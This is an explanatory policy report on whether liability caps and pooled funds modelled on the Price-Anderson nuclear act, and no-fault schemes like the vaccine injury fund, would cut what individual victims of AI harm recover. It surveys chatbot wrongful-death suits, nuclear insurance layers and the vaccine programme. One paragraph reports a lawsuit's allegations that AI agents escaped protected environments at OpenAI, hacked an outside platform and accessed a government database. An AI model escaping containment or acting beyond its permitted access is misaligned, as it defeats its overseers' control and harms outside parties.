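# Damage caps and pooled compensation funds for AI harm on the model of the Price-Anderson nuclear liability act

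## The proposal and the legal ideas behind it

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 US law that limits what the nuclear industry can owe after a reactor accident and makes all reactor operators share the cost. Since 2024, scholars, insurers and think tanks have proposed similar schemes for catastrophes that artificial intelligence might cause. These schemes would cap what the developer owes, often with a fund behind the cap and sometimes alongside a no-fault fund like those for vaccine injuries. But most of the people now suing AI companies for damages are individuals and families alleging a single injury or death. If Congress limited what AI developers owe for a catastrophe, would a person hurt by a chatbot or a faulty medical tool recover less?

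A cap of several billion dollars per disaster would not automatically reduce what a single family recovers, because the cap is far more than one family is likely to win. But a statute could still reduce that family's recovery if it defined "disaster" loosely or closed the state courts to AI claims in general.

### Suing over an injury

A tort claim is a civil claim for a wrong other than a breach of contract, such as a cyclist suing the driver who hit her for the hospital bill. In the United States, these claims rest mostly on state law. The usual ground is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. If a company sells dose-calculating software to hospitals without ever testing it on children's weights, and a child gets an adult dose, a jury could well find the company negligent. Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if it took reasonable care. For example, a quarry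 that blasts with dynamite must pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully the crew laid the charge.

Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products. Much of it is strict, meaning that the injured person need not prove carelessness. Someone scalded when the handle comes off a new kettle, for example, need only show that the kettle was defective and caused the injury. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture or a missing warning, and George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) applies these three categories to chatbots. Lawyers still dispute whether a chatbot is a product, a service or expression. The classification matters because products are subject to a developed set of rules that, according to the paper, some consider "highly punitive".

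Compensatory damages repay a loss, such as $200,000 for surgery and six months' lost wages. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant. For example, a jury might add $1 million if a software company had hidden a failed test. A law can limit one kind of damages without limiting the other.

Congress can also remove the claim itself through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, including the right to sue under it. If a federal statute made its own rules the only ones for injuries from licensed AI models, a Californian's negligence suit over such a model would fail regardless of the facts. To preserve some suits, drafters add a savings clause, which states which existing rights to sue the new law leaves in place.

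A plaintiff can also win and still not be paid in full, because the defendant may be judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay all the damages it owes. If a start-up with $50 million in combined assets and insurance causes $1 billion of damage, it will pay $50 million. The victims will never receive the other $950 million, and the start-up's managers had no financial reason to worry about it beforehand.

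### One $10 billion loss, four instruments

Public debate tends to conflate damage caps, immunity, industry pools and government backstops. Each can exist without the others, and they have very different effects on the same loss.

Suppose a widely used AI model fails inside hospital software and injures 10,000 patients before anybody notices. Each patient has losses of $1 million, for a total of $10 billion, and the developer has $3 billion in assets and insurance. The patients fare as follows, leaving aside lawyers' fees, other creditors and anything the hospitals might owe.

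| Rule in force | Developer pays | Other developers pay | Treasury pays | Each patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special law | $3 billion | nothing | nothing | $300,000 |
| Cap of $2 billion | $2 billion | nothing | nothing | $200,000 |
| Immunity | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| Industry pool of $4 billion | $3 billion | $4 billion | nothing | $700,000 |
| Government backstop | $3 billion | nothing | $7 billion | $1 million |

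A damage cap is a legal limit on the total a defendant must pay for one event or to one claimant. The cap in the table applies per event, and no fund covers the losses above it. How much victims lose to a cap depends on how much the defendant could otherwise pay. A $5 billion cap would take nothing from these patients, because their developer could never have paid more than $3 billion. If the developer had $30 billion, however, patients under the $2 billion cap would recover only a fifth of their losses instead of all of them. A cap per claimant, such as $250,000 a person, would reduce what a badly hurt patient recovers even in an ordinary case with no catastrophe.

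An immunity is a rule that the defendant owes nothing for a class of harm. Under an immunity, the developer keeps its $3 billion, and the patients must seek compensation from someone else, perhaps the hospitals if the statute does not protect them too. Critics sometimes call a cap a partial immunity, which is fair for a cap alone but misleading for a cap combined with a fund, because the fund pays victims.

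An industry pool is money that all firms in an industry must contribute to pay claims against any one of them. Here ten rival developers put in $400 million each. The pool does not limit the failed developer's liability, so the developer still owes the last $3 billion even though it has no money left. Firms can pay into a pool in advance or, as reactor operators do, only after an accident, when the payment is called a retrospective premium.

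A government backstop is a public promise to pay losses above what private insurance and the industry pool cover. Without a pool, the backstop starts once the developer's $3 billion is spent, and taxpayers bear most of the loss. The drafters would decide separately whether the developer must later repay the Treasury.

Price-Anderson combines a liability cap with a compensation pool, and a legislature could combine the two in other ways. In the hospital example, limiting total liability to $7 billion and adding the $4 billion pool would leave each patient with $700,000, the same amount as the pool without a cap. With the $30 billion developer, the same package would cost each patient $300,000. Knowing that a bill caps liability is therefore of little use to a victim without also knowing what money backs the cap and who the defendant is.

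### Routine injuries and the chatbot lawsuits

A routine AI injury is harm to one person or a few people from ordinary use of AI, of the kind courts already handle. "Routine" refers to the scale of the harm, not its severity. The best-known cases are about deaths, including those of several teenagers.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which runs a chatbot platform, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In their petition in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the law firms that brought the suit call it the nation's first wrongful-death case against an AI company. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any verdict, and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, leaving the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle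 lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the agreement in principle covered several families, that its terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Such a settlement may pay a family well, but it gives later courts no ruling to follow.

The larger group of cases is against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They claim that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denied that ChatGPT was to blame. The family's lawyer complained that the company was faulting Adam for using the chatbot "in the very way it was programmed to act" (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*,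 Claims Journal, 2025). Seven more suits followed in November 2025 on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drove people to suicide and delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025).

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered twelve such suits to be coordinated under one judge. OpenAI supported the move, but two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the proceeding, appointed four co-lead counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). These steps are slow but routine in mass-tort litigation. Press coverage up to early December 2026 shows no trial date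 and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses two of the questions still open: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and whether developers can use Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for what other people post.

In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count thirteen new complaints against OpenAI in two days in October. Four were private injury suits in San Francisco, and one was a proposed class action over children's data. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy organisation behind the injury suits, describes one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, and two on behalf of adults who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic. It expects these to join the coordinated proceeding. The other eight complaints came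 from state attorneys general, who mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. This is a deception claim, which does not depend on compensating any particular victim.

Other suits are pending in federal court. In one, against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the case in favour of a similar one in state court, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He did not rule on the merits. In another, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI responds that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple has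 sued Google, alleging that its Gemini model, on a school-issued laptop, coached their 13-year-old daughter in a suicide plot.

ChatGPT is a general chatbot that isn't sold as a medical device, but people use it as one, and some users or their families have sued. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that it designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor blames its medical advice for a delay in seeking care that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Of the current cases, these two are about the closest to the faulty medical tool in the opening question. Like all the unsettled cases here, they are so far only allegations.

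### Catastrophic harm

Catastrophic AI harm means many deaths or billions of dollars in losses from one event or one shared cause. It could come from misuse, such as an attacker using a capable model against a power grid, or from failure, as in the hospital example, where every copy of the model makes the same mistake in the same week. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that conventional insurance may be enough for harms such as copyright infringement, but that a grid attack could cost more than any single insurer has.

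Nothing of that size has happened yet, but some events of 2026 show how harm from a single cause could spread. Four advocacy groups describe them in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege that in July hundreds of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped supposedly protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. They also list unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups are litigants and their account favours their case, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the attorneys general could cite OpenAI's own admissions about the July break-in.

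The two kinds of harm are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. A patient in the hospital example has the same injury and the same $1 million loss as a patient whom the software harms on a day when it harms nobody else. They differ only under the trigger, the legal definition of which events fall under the special scheme. The chatbot suits could raise the same difficulty. To get their cases coordinated, the plaintiffs told the San Francisco Superior Court that the cases involved the same AI product and even the same version of it. If a statute added up all losses from a "shared cause", a developer facing thousands of such suits could use that argument to ask for the cap.

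### From reactors to AI models

The nuclear comparison entered AI policy through proposals on liability and insurance, and was familiar by 2026. It appeals because a reactor accident, like a potential AI catastrophe, would be rare, possibly enormous and hard for a private insurer to cover alone. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines nuclear liability alongside vaccine injury programmes and draws out several principles that might transfer to AI, including strict liability and pooled compensation. Tran also questions the use of public money, since vaccination and energy supply are public goods in a way that much commercial AI may not be. AI Frontiers suggests only that regulators could require catastrophe cover as a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants. These ideas remain proposals, and as far as public sources show in December 2026, no US law caps AI developers'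 liability on the Price-Anderson model.

The Trump administration has in the meantime relied on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue this law would work better than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that it may not be strong enough, and that few precedents settle how to divide the blame between a developer and the business or person using its model. It is therefore hard to measure how much a cap would cost victims, because nobody yet knows what they could recover without one.

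## How the nuclear scheme pays claims

Companies that wanted to build reactors in the 1950s did not know what they might owe after an accident. Federal law reserved nuclear power for the government until 1954, when Congress opened it to private firms. Chief Justice Warren Burger recounted in a 1978 Supreme Court opinion on the Price-Anderson Act that a consortium developed an experimental plant, but profits looked uncertain and the risks substantial. Testing could not rule out a major accident. At congressional hearings in 1956 and 1957, spokesmen for utilities and makers of reactor parts said categorically that they would not take part unless Congress limited their liability.

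Private insurance was not enough to cover a major reactor accident. Insurers had almost no accident record from which to set prices, and they would cover only about $60 million per accident. A utility that bought all the insurance available could still have been bankrupted by an accident at its reactor. A pump manufacturer was arguably worse off, since one modest sale could expose it to the same claims.

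Firms that want a cap have a reason to say they need one, so this testimony should be discounted somewhat. A federal trial court still relied heavily on it twenty years later in finding a "substantial likelihood" that the utility Duke Power would not finish and run two new plants without the Act. Critics of that finding argued that the government would have built reactors itself if private firms had stayed out. Chief Justice Burger replied only that private companies were in fact running the plants.

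### From public money to an industry pool

According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress wanted in 1957 to guarantee money for the victims of an unlikely but potentially catastrophic accident, and to cap liability so that a private nuclear industry would grow. Most of the guaranteed money came from taxpayers. Private insurance covered the first $60 million, the Treasury provided up to another $500 million, and nobody in the industry owed anything above the $560 million total.

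Congress added the industry pool, the feature that AI proposals most often borrow, only in 1975. To phase out the government's share, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975) required every reactor owner to contribute between $2 million and $5 million per reactor after an accident. By 1978, 63 private plants were operating and insurers had raised their limit to $140 million, so the Treasury's share had fallen to $105 million, and another 21 reactors would have eliminated it.

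| Year | Private policy | Premiums from all reactors | Treasury | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | nothing | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.8 billion | no fixed sum | $16.3 billion |

The cap did not change for those first two decades, while inflation cut its value by more than half. Congress then raised the maximum premium to $63 million per reactor in 1988 and to $95.8 million in 2005, and required the regulator to adjust the figure for inflation at least every five years. For large reactors, the cap is now the sum of the private policy and the premiums, so it rises when either does.

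Congress last extended the Act in March 2024, moving its expiry date from the end of 2025 to December 31, 2065. If the Act lapsed, existing reactors would keep their protection, but new ones would not be covered.

### The operator's own policy

Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor causes $5 billion of damage outside the site. A dairy farmer downwind loses a herd and a season's income, worth $400,000 in total. The farmer's own insurer owes nothing, because all US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents. The plant owner's liability insurance pays first.

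Each site must carry $500 million of this cover, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance and reinsurance companies. The average site with one reactor paid it about $1.1 million in 2025, or roughly $2,200 for each $1 million of cover. The policy pays for injury, illness, death, property damage and the living expenses of people who evacuate. It also covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, and accidents while fuel or waste is in storage or in transit.

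*The Public Health and Welfare*, the title of the U.S. Code that contains the Act, requires owners of large reactors to buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell at a reasonable price and on reasonable terms. The $500 million first layer therefore reflects how much insurance is available, not how much damage a reactor could do. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to cover cleaning up the plant itself. It added that rule after the Three Mile Island accident, out of concern that an owner might be unable to pay for the cleanup.

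### A bill for every reactor in the country

The owner's policy leaves $4.5 billion of the damage unpaid. At this point the owners of all the large reactors in the country owe retrospective premiums, in equal shares per reactor, whether or not they had anything to do with the accident. The most that the two layers can pay is:

total cover = primary policy + number of reactors × maximum premium per reactor

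The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* sets the maximum premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the pool: 94 that operate, plus Unit 1 at San Onofre in California, which no longer runs but still participates. That gives:

$500 million + 95 × $158.0 million = $15.5 billion

If claims and legal costs exceed even this, each owner can owe a surcharge of up to 5%, which lifts the maximum to $165.9 million:

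$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million = $16.3 billion

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives both totals and treats the higher one as the limit of the industry's liability. Some papers on AI use an older figure of about $13 billion for the second layer, which is now $15 billion before the surcharge and $15.8 billion with it. An American Nuclear Society background paper, written when the maximum premium was $95.8 million, gives just over $10 billion for both layers together.

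The total also depends on how many reactors are in the pool. The owners of three closed reactors plan to restart them within four years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). If all three joined the pool and no others left, the total would rise by about $500 million. The total falls when a closed reactor leaves the pool, but an accident at one of the remaining plants would be just as expensive.

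In the $5 billion accident, each reactor's share is about $47 million, well below the maximum. But no owner has to pay more than $24,714,000 per reactor in one calendar year for one accident, so the farmer and the other claimants would wait for a second round of payments. The pool can collect about $2.3 billion a year, and collecting the full premium would take seven annual instalments. The Congressional Research Service notes that the yearly limit protects reactor owners from a sudden burden but could also slow payments to the public. To cover the shortfall in the meantime, the NRC can ask Congress for an advance, or borrow from the Treasury if Congress has approved it. Later premiums repay the advance with interest.

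A pool that collects after an accident depends on its members being able to pay at that time. Every year each owner must show the NRC that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that it could raise the cash within three months. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf and then gains a lien on all the owner's property. The NRC can also suspend and eventually revoke the owner's operating licence. A body collecting retrospective premiums from AI developers could not threaten to do the same unless developers also needed a licence to operate.

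These safeguards work best when only one owner is in financial trouble. A severe accident could lead regulators to shut other reactors of the same design, and their owners would then owe premiums on plants that earned nothing. Widespread shutdowns are a realistic possibility, since Japan had no reactor running for nearly two years from September 2013. Concentrated ownership adds to the strain, because a company with twenty reactors would owe up to $3.3 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The NRC may reduce a year's payment in cases of undue hardship, but the owner must make up the difference later, with interest.

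The size of the pool also depends on what counts as one reactor. Congress allows several small reactors on one site to count as a single unit if each produces between 100 and 300 megawatts and together they produce no more than 1,300. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would therefore owe at most $165.9 million instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts are not part of the pool. Their owners buy between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million, much as it did for the whole industry in 1957. Several of the designs now in development are that small. If they replaced large reactors, the pool would shrink even if the total number of reactors grew. An AI pool would need a similar counting rule, and developers, like reactor owners, would have a financial stake in how Congress wrote it.

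### What Congress has promised above the cap

Now suppose the accident causes $30 billion of damage instead of $5 billion. The two layers pay $16.3 billion, and the owners' liability ends there. If every claimant took the same proportional cut, the farmer would get about $217,000 of the $400,000. In practice the farmer would get a little less, because court-approved legal costs come out of the same fund.

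The farmer would depend on Congress for the rest. Congress has committed in the U.S. Code to review any such disaster and take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public". The NRC surveys the damage and reports on it. Within 90 days of a court's finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess, one or more plans for paying all valid claims, and suggested sources of funding. A Senate committee has 20 days to consider a plan before supporters can force it onto the floor, where debate is limited to ten hours. The plan fails unless the Senate passes a resolution approving it within 60 days of session.

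None of this commits Congress to a particular sum or source of money. It is a weaker promise than the government backstop in the hospital example, because one Congress cannot force a later one to appropriate money. But political pressure after a nuclear disaster would be enormous. Congress also expressly kept the option of taxing reactor owners to pay for the excess, so the cap protects the industry from further liability in court but not from a later tax.

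Public money does back a separate group of facilities, those that contractors run for the Department of Energy. The contractors' liability is capped at $16.6 billion per accident in the United States, and the department can cover all of it, in which case taxpayers would pay all of the victims' compensation.

### Whom victims can sue and what they must prove

Reactor owners take on all the liability to the public for a nuclear accident, including liability that would otherwise fall on their suppliers. Lawyers call this exclusive liability, or channelling. In the United States, victims may sue the company that made a faulty valve, but the plant owner's insurance and the industry pool pay what that company owes. In many other countries, victims can sue only the operator. Channelling spares victims an argument over whether a faulty part or the plant's operators caused the accident, and it spares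 each supplier the cost of buying its own cover for the same accident. It also means that a supplier whose part failed may pay the victims nothing.

Victims also have less to prove after a severe release. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 89-645* (1966) lets the NRC require owners and insurers to waive certain defences in advance for any "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". They cannot argue that the owner took reasonable care or that the claimant was careless, and they cannot claim immunity as a charity or a public body. They also cannot object that a suit is late if it was filed within three years of when the claimant could reasonably have discovered the injury and its cause. Congress removed an outer limit of twenty years in 1988, which matters for cancers that develop slowly. Owners and insurers can still argue that the claimant failed to limit the damage or caused it deliberately, and the waivers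 apply only up to the cap. The result is close to strict liability, although a claimant must still show that radiation from the accident caused the harm.

The NRC decides whether an event qualifies, using strict criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations. In 1980 it concluded that Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at a commercial US plant, was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so people who sued over that accident did not benefit from the waivers.

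Other parts of the Act have no such threshold. The 1975 law defined a "nuclear incident" as any occurrence that causes injury, illness, death or property damage from nuclear material, with no minimum number of victims or amount of loss. Since 1988, a defendant or the NRC has been able to move any lawsuit over such an incident from state court to the federal court for the district where the incident happened. Before then, only lawsuits over extraordinary occurrences could be moved. State law still governs most of the substance of a claim where it is consistent with the Act, and courts have applied this arrangement to claims about low-level radiation that are far below the cap. A person with a small nuclear claim therefore loses the choice of a state court, even though the cap does not reduce their compensation.

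The Price-Anderson Act bars punitive damages only against a defendant whose bill the United States must pay under an indemnity agreement. This keeps taxpayers from paying for a punishment, and it covers the Energy Department's contractors and the smallest reactors. Private insurance and premiums from other reactor owners pay for an accident at a large commercial plant, so the ban does not obviously apply there. Congress could write an AI cap the same way, barring punitive damages only where public money was at stake.

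### When the fund is too small

In ordinary litigation, if a defendant cannot pay everyone, the first plaintiffs to win may take most of the money and leave little or nothing for people who fall ill ten years later. Price-Anderson has a procedure to prevent this. Once the federal court finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers and others need its permission to pay out more than 15% of the cap in total. That threshold is currently about $2.4 billion. The court normally gives permission only when the payments fit a plan for distributing the whole fund.

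The NRC must propose such a plan, and any interested person may offer another. The plan must set aside money for personal injuries, property damage and illnesses not yet discovered, and it may put some groups of claimants ahead of others. The judge can change the plan or replace it. A proportional cut for everyone, as in the farmer's case, is therefore only one possibility. A court could well decide to compensate people with radiation sickness in full before a farm business recovers half its losses. The chief judge can also appoint a panel of judges to combine similar cases, assign them and set special rules to speed them up.

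Because evacuees need money immediately, the Act has since 1966 allowed emergency payments before anyone has admitted or proved liability. Recipients keep the right to sue, and the payment counts towards any later settlement.

### What Three Mile Island cost

The only large test of the scheme came on March 28, 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Their adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return any unspent money, and recipients sent back several thousand dollars. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

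Litigation took much longer. The insurers settled a class action over economic losses, but the last case did not end until 2003, 24 years after the accident. Altogether they paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, roughly half of the $140 million in private insurance available at the time.

The first layer evidently worked for people with simple, immediate losses. The rest of the scheme is untested, because no accident in the United States has exhausted the operator's policy. No reactor owner has paid a retrospective premium for someone else's accident, no court has had to ration the fund, Congress has never had to honour its promise, and the cap has never reduced what a victim received.

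### The Supreme Court and the cap

In 1973, residents near Duke Power's two planned plants, an environmental group and a labour union challenged the Act. The trial court ruled for them, holding that the cap bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness and gave victims nothing in exchange for the rights it took away. It also thought it unfair to make victims bear the cost of a technology that benefited everyone. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 1978 in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc.*

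The cap survived largely because Burger treated it as an ordinary economic regulation, which courts presume to be constitutional unless a challenger shows that the legislature acted arbitrarily and irrationally. Congress wanted private firms to build reactors, and the record showed that a cap would encourage them. Burger conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in some sense, since nobody could estimate the losses well. He accepted $560 million because an accident above the cap was extremely unlikely and because Congress had promised to act if one happened.

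Burger also rejected the claim that the cap would encourage carelessness. He reasoned that it left licensing as strict as before, and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in any accident at its own plant. This reasoning covers accidents that ruin the plant, but it applies less to precautions that mainly benefit the neighbours.

Finally, the Court held that the Act gave victims a "reasonably just substitute" for their ordinary right to sue. Without it, they would be suing a utility or a parts maker that might run out of money early on. The Act gave them an assured fund, a commitment from Congress and, after a severe accident, the right to compensation without proving fault. Burger was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' reply that the waiver of defences was worth little because courts would probably have imposed strict liability on reactor owners anyway.

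Three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was constitutional. Potter Stewart, one of the three, could not see how residents who complained of warmer lake water had standing to challenge a limit on compensation for an accident that had not happened. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania came nine months after the ruling, and payouts for it stayed far below the cap.

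*Duke Power* would help Congress defend a cap on AI liability, since courts would probably apply the same lenient standard. But several of the Court's reasons depended on other parts of the nuclear scheme, including federal licensing and a fund of known size, and a cap on AI damages alone would have none of these. Courts might still uphold it, but its defenders would have to rely on the lenient standard much more than Burger did.

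### Fukushima and the Paris Convention

Japan does not cap a reactor operator's liability. Under its 1961 compensation law, the operator alone is liable, and victims do not have to prove fault. When an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the law required ¥120 billion (then about $1.5 billion) of insurance or other security per site. Damage to the public has since exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service.

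The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, could not have paid that sum and stayed in business. To keep it solvent, the Japanese parliament set up a public body in 2011 to supply it with money for compensation, which the company and the country's other nuclear operators are to repay over several decades. The state took majority control of the company the following year. The arrangement is a version of retrospective premiums, but Japan had to design it during the crisis. Unlimited liability did not by itself produce the money, but it meant that Japanese victims already had a legal claim against the company for everything they had lost. American victims would have no claim above the Price-Anderson cap until Congress gave them one.

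The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident like Fukushima at an American plant would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion. Three Fukushima reactors released radiation at once, so the calculation counts the second layer three times, and every reactor in the United States would owe almost $500 million. If a court decided that the three releases were a single incident, the limit would fall by about $31 billion, to $16.3 billion, even though the damage would be the same. A statute that capped AI liability "per event" would be open to the same dispute over what counts as one event whenever several copies or versions of a model failed together.

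Many European countries with reactors belong to the Paris Convention, a 1960 treaty that also makes the operator exclusively liable without proof of fault. Under amendments that took effect in January 2022, each member must make its operators liable for at least €700 million. A supplementary treaty, the Brussels Convention, adds two layers of public money. The country where the plant stands raises the total to €1.2 billion, and the member countries jointly contribute another €300 million. Countries can go beyond these minimums, and Germany makes its operators' liability unlimited.

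The United States belongs to a different treaty, the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, which took effect in 2015. The treaty would add only about $57 million in compensation after an American accident. It appeals to US exporters mainly because it makes their liability abroad more predictable. American suppliers must fund the country's share of compensation for accidents elsewhere, under a formula that the Department of Energy had still not settled in early 2025.

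The European layers total €1.5 billion, around a tenth of the American fund and less than 2% of the reported damage from Fukushima, the worst accident on record in a country with a comparable nuclear industry. American and European governments chose sums that insurers, operators and treasuries would agree to provide in advance, and those sums are much smaller than the damage from Fukushima.

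## How vaccine injury funds treat individual claims

Nuclear liability law deals with one accident that hurts many people at once, whereas vaccine injuries happen one at a time, in unrelated cases. Congress created a fund for people injured by vaccines in 1986, and more than 13,000 have since won compensation. Routine AI injuries also arise one at a time, so the vaccine fund is better evidence than Price-Anderson of what happens to an ordinary claimant once Congress moves a class of injuries out of the courts.

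Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act because manufacturers were leaving the market. Tran recounts in *Who Foots the Bill?* that after a surge of lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus, only one American company still made it by 1984. The act shielded manufacturers from liability and created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP), a no-fault fund that pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone did wrong.

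### From the injection to a decision

Manufacturers pay an excise tax of $0.75 for each disease that a dose protects against, so the tax is $0.75 on a flu shot and $2.25 on the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. The fund therefore has money before anyone is hurt, whereas reactor owners pay most of their share only after an accident. The tax can be small because there are many doses and few serious injuries. *Data & Statistics* (2026), from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, reports about 5.65 billion doses from 2006 to 2024 and roughly one compensated person per million doses. Payments over those fiscal years, including lawyers' fees, came to about $3.7 billion, or 66 cents a dose.

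Suppose a 40-year-old teacher gets a flu shot and ten days later develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. She cannot work for eight months. The Act bars her from suing the manufacturer for more than $1,000 until she has gone through the VICP. She has three years from her first symptom to file a petition, which is formally against the Secretary of Health and Human Services. If she had recovered within six months, she would normally get nothing from the fund.

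When a teacher files a claim for Guillain-Barré syndrome that began ten days after a flu vaccine, government reviewers compare her medical records with the Vaccine Injury Table. This regulation lists 16 kinds of vaccine, the injuries associated with each and the period after vaccination in which each injury appears. The period for Guillain-Barré syndrome after a flu vaccine is 3 to 42 days, so the vaccine is presumed to have caused her illness, and the government must prove another cause to avoid paying.

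If the illness had started on day 50, she would have to prove that the vaccine caused it. She would need a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and timing that fits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). She still would not have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes this standard as generally much less burdensome than that of an ordinary tort suit.

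One of eight special masters, officers of the US Court of Federal Claims, hears the case without a jury. Of the 11,050 compensated petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, the government conceded 4,010 and settled 6,506 without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury. Special masters or judges decided only the other 534. Either side can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims and then to a federal appeals court, but both courts defer to the special master on the facts.

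### What claimants receive, and when

An award covers medical care and lost earnings with no fixed ceiling, so a child who needs nursing for life can receive millions. Pain and suffering is capped at $250,000, the estate of someone who dies receives a flat $250,000, and nobody receives punitive damages. Both amounts date from 1986, and inflation has since cut their value by about two-thirds. These limits most affect people whose losses are mainly not financial, such as the parents of a child who has died.

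Whether such a fund is a good deal for a claimant depends on how strong their case would be in court. A family whose teenager has died might have a 10% chance of winning a $3 million verdict. After the lawyer takes a third, the suit would be worth $200,000 to them on average. A fund that paid $250,000 to three in four families, which is about the VICP's success rate for petitions filed since 2006, would be worth $187,500 on average, with less delay and strain. If the family had a 50% chance in court, the suit would be worth $1 million and the fund would be a bad deal.

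The average award in fiscal year 2025 was about $138,000, down from roughly $780,000 in 1998. A change in who files claims probably explains much of the fall. Flu vaccine joined the programme in 2005, which brought in many adults, and in 2017 the government added shoulder injuries from badly placed injections to its injury table.

The fund pays claimants' lawyers separately, and they may not take a share of the award. It usually pays them even when the claim fails, if they had a reasonable basis for it and acted in good faith. In fiscal year 2025, their fees and costs made up 31% of the fund's total spending, close to the third that lawyers commonly take from a verdict.

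The programme is slower than Congress intended. Special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days, but HRSA puts the average at two to three years. A 2014 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that petitions filed since 1999 took an average of five and a half years, or three and a half excluding the thousands that claimed vaccines had caused autism. The law still allows only eight special masters, even though new petitions rose 62% in ten years, to 1,301 in fiscal year 2025. About 3,400 petitions were pending in August 2026, more than two and a half years' work at the current pace.

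### The right to refuse the award

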